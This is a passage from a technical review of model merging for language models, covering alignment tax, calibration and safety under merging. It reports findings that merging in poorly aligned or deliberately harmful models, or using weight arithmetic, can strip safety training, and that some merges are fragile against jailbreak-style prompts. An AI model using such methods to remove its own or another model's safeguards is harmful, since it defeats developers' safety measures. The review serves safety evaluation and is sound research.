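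If each reward measures a different value, the soup depends on a single reward model for each value. An expert trained for helpfulness cannot correct for a faulty harmlessness reward model, such as the one in Lee and colleagues' tests that scored refusals of innocent questions above answers. A developer could guard against errors that vary between runs by using WARM to build a separate averaged reward model for each value, then training one expert on each. With three values and six reward models per value, this would take 18 reward-model runs but only three reinforcement learning runs.

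## Forgetting, calibration and safety in merged models

Even an accurate reward model measures only the qualities it was trained to score. A policy can therefore gain reward while it gets worse at translation, becomes overconfident in its answers or stops refusing dangerous requests. Other tests can detect these changes, but how well a merged model appears to do on them depends partly on the baseline. Researchers usually compare it with the starting model, the best expert, the average of the experts, or a model trained on all the data.

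### The alignment tax

Preference training can damage a model's existing skills, a loss called the alignment tax. In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) measured this loss on OpenLLaMA-3B. They fine-tuned the model on shared chatbot conversations to get a reference policy, then trained it on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. In each round, the model generated several responses to every prompt and was trained to imitate the one that a reward model scored highest.

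The alignment tax is the drop in test scores from the reference policy to the trained policy. As the reward rose, reading comprehension and French-to-English translation steadily worsened, while scores on commonsense questions rose at first and then fell.

The remedy that worked best was to average the trained policy with the reference policy it started from, giving the trained policy a share $\alpha$ and the reference policy $1-\alpha$. WARP later used the same step to reduce KL divergence. The result is a two-model soup in which one model has had no preference training.

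A quadratic approximation suggests why averaging the trained weights with those of the reference policy should help. Suppose that the reward peaks at the trained weights, the older skills peak at the reference policy, and both fall off quadratically. With weight $\alpha$ on the trained model, the averaged model keeps $1-(1-\alpha)^2$ of the gain in reward and has $\alpha^2$ of the loss in older skills. At the halfway point, it keeps 75% of the gain and has 25% of the loss.

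Lin and colleagues compared averaging with early stopping, penalties on changes to the weights, low-rank adapters and training the policy to match the reference policy's outputs. All of these reduced forgetting but also lowered reward, and averaging gave a better trade-off than nearly all of them. They also tried mixing pre-training text into the preference training. Even with four times as much of this text as preference data, the result was worse than averaging on two of three benchmarks. This is their closest comparison with a model trained on all the data, but it is weak because the added text was only about 0.01% of the original pre-training data.

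### Why different layers get different coefficients

To explain these results, Lin and colleagues use a simplified network much like the one in the argument for WARM. Two models each rely on $n$ features of the input, of which $n_o$ are the same, and any feature can fail. If the two tasks are similar enough that each model's features are useful for the other's task, the averaged model is as reliable as a single model with

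$$\frac{2n^2}{n+n_o}$$

features. With ten features each and no overlap, that is 20. With complete overlap it is 10, so averaging adds nothing. If the tasks have nothing in common, one model's features are no help with the other's task, and this benefit disappears.

The early layers of a language model handle basic features such as word meanings, which translation and polite conversation both need. The argument therefore implies that averaging should help most in those layers. To test this, the researchers split OpenLLaMA's 26 layers into three blocks and averaged one block at a time, keeping the other two as they were after preference training. Averaging the first block improved both the reward and the older skills. They saw the same effect in models trained with PPO and DPO.

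They then gave each of the three blocks its own coefficient. They fixed the average of the coefficients at a chosen $\alpha$ and searched for the values that gave the highest reward. They measured only reward during the search, and relied on the fixed average to limit forgetting. Three blocks worked better than a single coefficient for the whole network, but six or nine blocks worked slightly less well than three. With more coefficients to adjust, the search reached a higher reward, but the model lost more reading comprehension.

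The method also improved two publicly released models already trained with DPO. For Zephyr-7B-β, which is based on Mistral-7B, the win rate against GPT-4 rose from 8.1% to 9.3%, the reading score from 37.5 to 38.9 and the translation score from 36.6 to 37.2. For a version based on Gemma-7B, the win rate rose only from 11.3% to 11.5%, and the reading score from 41.2 to 42.5. These comparisons are with the DPO-trained models alone, so without scores for the supervised models that preceded them, we can't tell how much of the alignment tax the method recovered.

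Lin and colleagues recommend $\alpha=0.2$, which they found reduces the alignment tax without hurting preference performance. But by their definition of $\alpha$, that model is 80% reference policy, and under the quadratic approximation it would keep only 36% of the gain in reward. Either the reward levels off early as $\alpha$ increases, or the recommended 0.2 is really the reference policy's share. Given this ambiguity, it is safer to plot the whole curve than to copy the number.

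Rewarded soups can use the same remedy if the merging coefficients sum to less than one:

$$\theta_{\text{ref}} + \sum_i\lambda_i(\theta_i-\theta_{\text{ref}}) = \Big(1-\sum_i\lambda_i\Big)\theta_{\text{ref}} + \sum_i\lambda_i\theta_i .$$

Any share of the average not given to the experts goes to the reference policy. An ordinary soup gives the reference policy no share, so if every expert has forgotten how to translate, averaging them probably won't restore the skill.

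### Confidence that matches accuracy

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that answers it gives with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. The usual measure is the expected calibration error. Researchers sort a model's $n$ answers into groups by confidence, and average the gap between confidence and accuracy:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_b-\text{confidence}_b\big|,$$

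where $n_b$ is the number of answers in group $b$. A model that is 90% sure of everything and right 40% of the time has an error of 0.5.

*Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (Hu, Minixhofer and Collier, 2025) found errors of about that size in released chat models. It compared pre-trained and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-3 (1 to 27 billion parameters), Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1. Instruction tuning here includes everything the developers did after pre-training, so the results don't isolate the effect of preference training. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, tuning raised the Gemma models' average confidence from around 40% to over 90% with no matching rise in accuracy.

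They then interpolated between the two versions, mostly with the spherical formula. The table shows Gemma-3-12B. MMLU-Pro is a test of knowledge and reasoning, IFEval checks whether a model obeys explicit instructions, and ToxiGen is a safety test built on toxic statements. Lower is better for calibration error, and higher is better for the rest:

| Share of the tuned model | MMLU-Pro accuracy | Calibration error on MMLU-Pro | IFEval | ToxiGen |
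|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 42.4 | 0.024 | 19.4 | 43.2 |
| 50% | 44.1 | 0.265 | 47.5 | 43.3 |
| 70% | 43.2 | 0.352 | 55.5 | 54.6 |
| 90% | 41.4 | 0.430 | 76.2 | 58.2 |
| 100% | 39.8 | 0.533 | 77.1 | 86.4 |

Averaging the two models equally produces a model that is more accurate than either, with half the tuned model's calibration error. The accuracy gain is more surprising, because the calibration error is close to 0.28, the mean of the two original models' errors, and so changed roughly in proportion to the averaging. Accuracy rose by more than four percentage points over the tuned model for the 12- and 27-billion-parameter versions, but only marginally for smaller ones.

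The same halfway model lost almost 30 points on IFEval, which makes it a poor assistant. A 90% share is more practical because it loses one point on IFEval and removes about a fifth of the calibration error. The trade-off is better on some tests. For Llama-3.1-8B on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, a 90% share cut calibration error from 0.198 to 0.074 and slightly raised accuracy.

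A developer who cares only about calibration can use temperature scaling, a simpler method that divides all the model's output scores by a constant to make it less confident. Hu and colleagues correctly point out that this needs labelled examples for each task and cannot improve accuracy, but it also does not affect the model's ability to follow instructions. The case for averaging is stronger when varied answers matter. On SimBench, which tests how well a model predicts the spread of answers that groups of people give, the best merged model scored 20.4, against 18.2 for the tuned model and 7.7 for the pre-trained one.

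Tuning also may not harm calibration as consistently as these results suggest. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) does report harm, with instruction tuning raising accuracy by 3.7% and calibration error by 13.1% on average across six models. But *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026), a study of how well models sort users' requests by purpose, found that tuning worsened calibration in five of eight pairs of models and improved it in the other three. Qwen2.5-7B's calibration error fell from 0.173 to 0.066 in that study, whereas Hu and colleagues saw it rise from 0.06 to 0.45 on MMLU-Pro. The tasks differed, and the intent study could only approximate confidence from the models' free-text answers. Developers should therefore measure calibration on the intended task before sacrificing anything else to improve it.

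The safety results are more worrying. A model with a 90% tuned share scored 58.2 on ToxiGen, whereas a straight line between its parents' scores would put it at about 82. Qwen2.5-7B fell just as sharply, from 82.8 to 58.1. Hu and colleagues argue that a merge is at least as safe as the pre-trained model, which anyone can already download, but their Qwen merges all scored slightly below that model's 60.3. ToxiGen may exaggerate the damage, though. Gemma's score stayed at 43.2 or 43.3 for every share up to 50%, which suggests that the test responds to a threshold rather than to gradual changes. Scores on a test of hazardous knowledge hardly changed. Even so, a merge that loses almost nothing on IFEval can lose a great deal on another test.

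### One unsafe ingredient

Averaging a fine-tuned model with the model it was fine-tuned from mixes in weights that have had less safety training. Merging specialist models can do the same unintentionally, because many mathematics and medical models never had safety training or lost its effects during later fine-tuning.

In *Model Merging and Safety Alignment: One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch*, Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues (2024) found that merging safety-trained models with poorly aligned specialists produced models less safe than the aligned ones that went into them. They used Llama Guard, a safety classifier, to judge the merged models' responses to a fixed set of prompts. To preserve safety as one more skill, they generated artificial safety examples and used them alongside examples of the specialist skills to choose the merging ratios. Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026) point out in *When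 Skills Meet Safety* that a developer has to repeat this optimisation for every new merge. *LED-Merging* (2025) describes the same problem when a safety-aligned model is merged with a mathematics model, since the result can be good at mathematics but also write harmful text. Its method tries to keep the neurons that matter for safety separate from those that matter for the skill.

Later results suggest that the damage depends heavily on the model receiving the new skill. Ma and colleagues made 120 merges from three chat models, using four merging methods and five strengths. They tested each on 400 harmful requests, and counted a failure only if two classifiers both judged the response harmful. With a harmless mathematics skill, the comparison with the starting model came out as follows:

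| Starting model | Harmful responses before merging | After adding the mathematics skill |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20% | As low as 9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17% | As low as 7% |
| Mistral-7B | 48% | At least 51% |

The choice of merging method made almost no difference. Ma and colleagues found that most of the apparent safety improvement from teaching Qwen and Llama mathematics came from requests for copyrighted text, which the classifiers had scored unreliably. A fairer reading is that these two well-aligned models stayed as safe after merging, while a weakly aligned one became less safe.

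Passing such a test is also limited evidence of safety. Merges based on Qwen2.5, with 7 or 14 billion parameters, looked safe on direct harmful requests but were fragile against prompts designed to get around refusals. The Llama merges held up much better. According to Ma and colleagues, the starting model was often already fragile, so comparing a merge with that model would not show the fragility as harm caused by merging.

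A model used in a merge can also be harmful by design, and *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* warns that the same weight arithmetic that adds safety to a model can remove it.

### Adding alignment to a specialist

The same arithmetic can make an unsafe specialist model safer. In *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs*, Thakkar, Fournier and colleagues (2025) added two sets of weight changes, both at full strength, to the pre-trained Llama-3-8B. One set came from a version trained on medicine or finance, and the other from Meta's chat version. The merged models were about as safe as the chat model and nearly matched the specialists on domain knowledge.

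Thakkar and colleagues also compared the medical merge with the more obvious approach, which is to give the specialist preference training of its own. They used ORPO, with these results:

| Method | Medical score | Safe responses |
|---|---|---|
| ORPO with low-rank adapters | 59.75 | 81.46% |
| The same, with data from *Safe RLHF* | 60.29 | 86.13% |
| ORPO on all the weights | 58.58 | 89.55% |
| Merge | 61.33 | 99.67% |

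The merged model does better on both measures, but the comparison favors it. It reused the safety training in Meta's chat model, which already had a near-perfect score on these tests, while each ORPO run used a single public dataset. The table shows that reusing good safety training can work better than repeating it with limited resources. The 99.67% rate on harmful requests also doesn't measure how often the model would refuse a harmless medical question.

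Adding changes at full strength worked better here than spherical interpolation of the complete models, which was about 10% less safe, as the quadratic picture predicts for unrelated changes. The method also worked for a coding model based on Qwen2.5, but with a mathematics model from the same family, both safety and mathematical skill got worse. Thakkar and colleagues suspect that mathematical reasoning is especially sensitive to changes in the weights. Distance from the original model is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since Wang found large loss barriers for both coding and mathematics versions of Qwen2.5.

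Averaging can also help a safe model stay safe when its owner fine-tunes it for a new task. *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (2025) reports that averaging the weights from before and after fine-tuning reduced the loss of safety and improved performance on the task, with no additional safety data. Here the starting model supplies the alignment, whereas in Lin and colleagues' use of the same remedy it supplied the older skills and the trained model supplied the alignment.

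### Refusal survives and judgment does not

"Safety" covers several abilities, and a merge can keep one while destroying another. Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, trained two copies of Gemma-3-1B. One learned to grade how harmful a medical prompt was on a four-step scale, and the other learned to refuse harmful requests. They compared the merged models with each expert separately:

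| Model | Correct harm grades | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.3% | 28.7% | 92.9% |
| Grading expert | 77.0% | 0.8% | 100.0% |
| Refusal expert | 0.8% | 88.0% | 73.8% |
| Equal average | 12.7% | 81.1% | 81.0% |
| TIES | 0.6% | 82.2% | 74.3% |

The averaged model kept nearly all of the refusal expert's behaviour but lost most of the grading expert's. Guessing would get 25% of the grades right. Testing only refusals would have missed the loss in grading.

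The two experts' weight changes were almost perpendicular, so they did not oppose each other. But the refusal expert's changes were four to five times as large in every layer, so it dominated the result when the two were merged with equal coefficients. It had also trained on 29 times as much data. When Choudhary and colleagues cut that data to match, the equal average still graded only 10.5% of prompts correctly, and its refusal rate fell to 58.8%, so data size is not the full explanation. They suggest scaling both experts' changes to the same length before merging, but have not yet tried it. They also used only equal coefficients, and a larger one for the grading expert might have preserved more of its grading ability.

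In a rewarded soup, a coefficient of 0.5 does not guarantee an expert half the influence, because influence also depends on how much training changed the expert's weights. Ordinary experts train with the same settings and a KL penalty, which should keep these changes closer in size, but the sizes are easy to check before merging.

### Agents

Merging is attractive for agents, which use tools and work through tasks in many steps, because each kind of task needs its own training environment. *Behavior Knowledge Merge in Reinforced Agentic Models* (Yuan, Shi and colleagues, 2026) merged three agents that other groups had trained from Qwen2.5-7B by reinforcement learning. One wrote code, one used tools, and one handled very long documents using a memory.

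Training changed 3.2% of the weights in the coding agent, 46.2% in the tool agent and 54.3% in the memory agent. Many of these weights changed in only one agent, so a plain average shrinks those changes to a third of their size, and performance on that agent's own tasks drops sharply. Yuan and colleagues therefore average only the weights that several agents changed, and keep the other changes at full size or scale them up slightly. Their merged model had the best average over 12 tasks and the top score on nine of them, and it beat the specialist agents in their own fields.

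Comparing the merged model with each specialist is a demanding test, but all 12 tasks measured skill, not safety. Safety may be harder to preserve in agents than in chat models. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026), which studies agent training, not merging, argues that ordinary safety training breaks down when a model uses tools. Such training judges the final response, but the harm can come from an earlier step, such as opening a private file or entering a password. A merged agent could therefore be unsafe even if it kept every refusal that a chat model had learned.

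### How the comparison changes the verdict

Huang and colleagues' soup of a helpfulness expert and a harmlessness expert gave harmless responses to 60.4% of harmful requests. Whether that is good depends on the comparison:

| Compared with | Harmless responses | The soup's advantage, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 46.7% | +13.7 |
| One model trained with DPO on all the data | 56.2% | +4.2 |
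| Average of the two experts | 60.2% | +0.2 |
| Harmlessness expert | 90.4% | −30.0 |

The scores for the separate experts come from Huang and colleagues' preliminary experiment, which used different helpfulness data, so the third row is approximate. The soup was safer than the starting model and beat joint training, but it did no better than picking one of the two experts at random for each request, and it lost most of what the harmlessness expert had learned.

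Each of these comparisons is valid for a different question. Joint training is the right comparison for a developer deciding how to use a fixed dataset. *Mix Data or Merge Models? Optimizing for Performance and Safety in Multilingual Contexts* (distinct from Yang and colleagues' similarly titled paper) makes that comparison across six languages. It reports that merging improved safety by up to 10% and general performance by up to 8%, though not with every merging method.

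The average of the experts is a lenient standard for a merged model's safety, because one unsafe expert lowers it. If one expert responds safely 98% of the time and another 40%, a merge that is safe 70% of the time beats their average of 69% but gives harmful responses 15 times as often as the safer expert. In Huang and colleagues' case, the harmlessness expert is a strict standard, because it won only 35.9% of helpfulness comparisons, against 67.3% for the soup, and few people would want to use it. But if a developer wants to merge a new skill into a safe and useful model that is already in service, the merge should be compared with that model, because the developer can always keep it unchanged.
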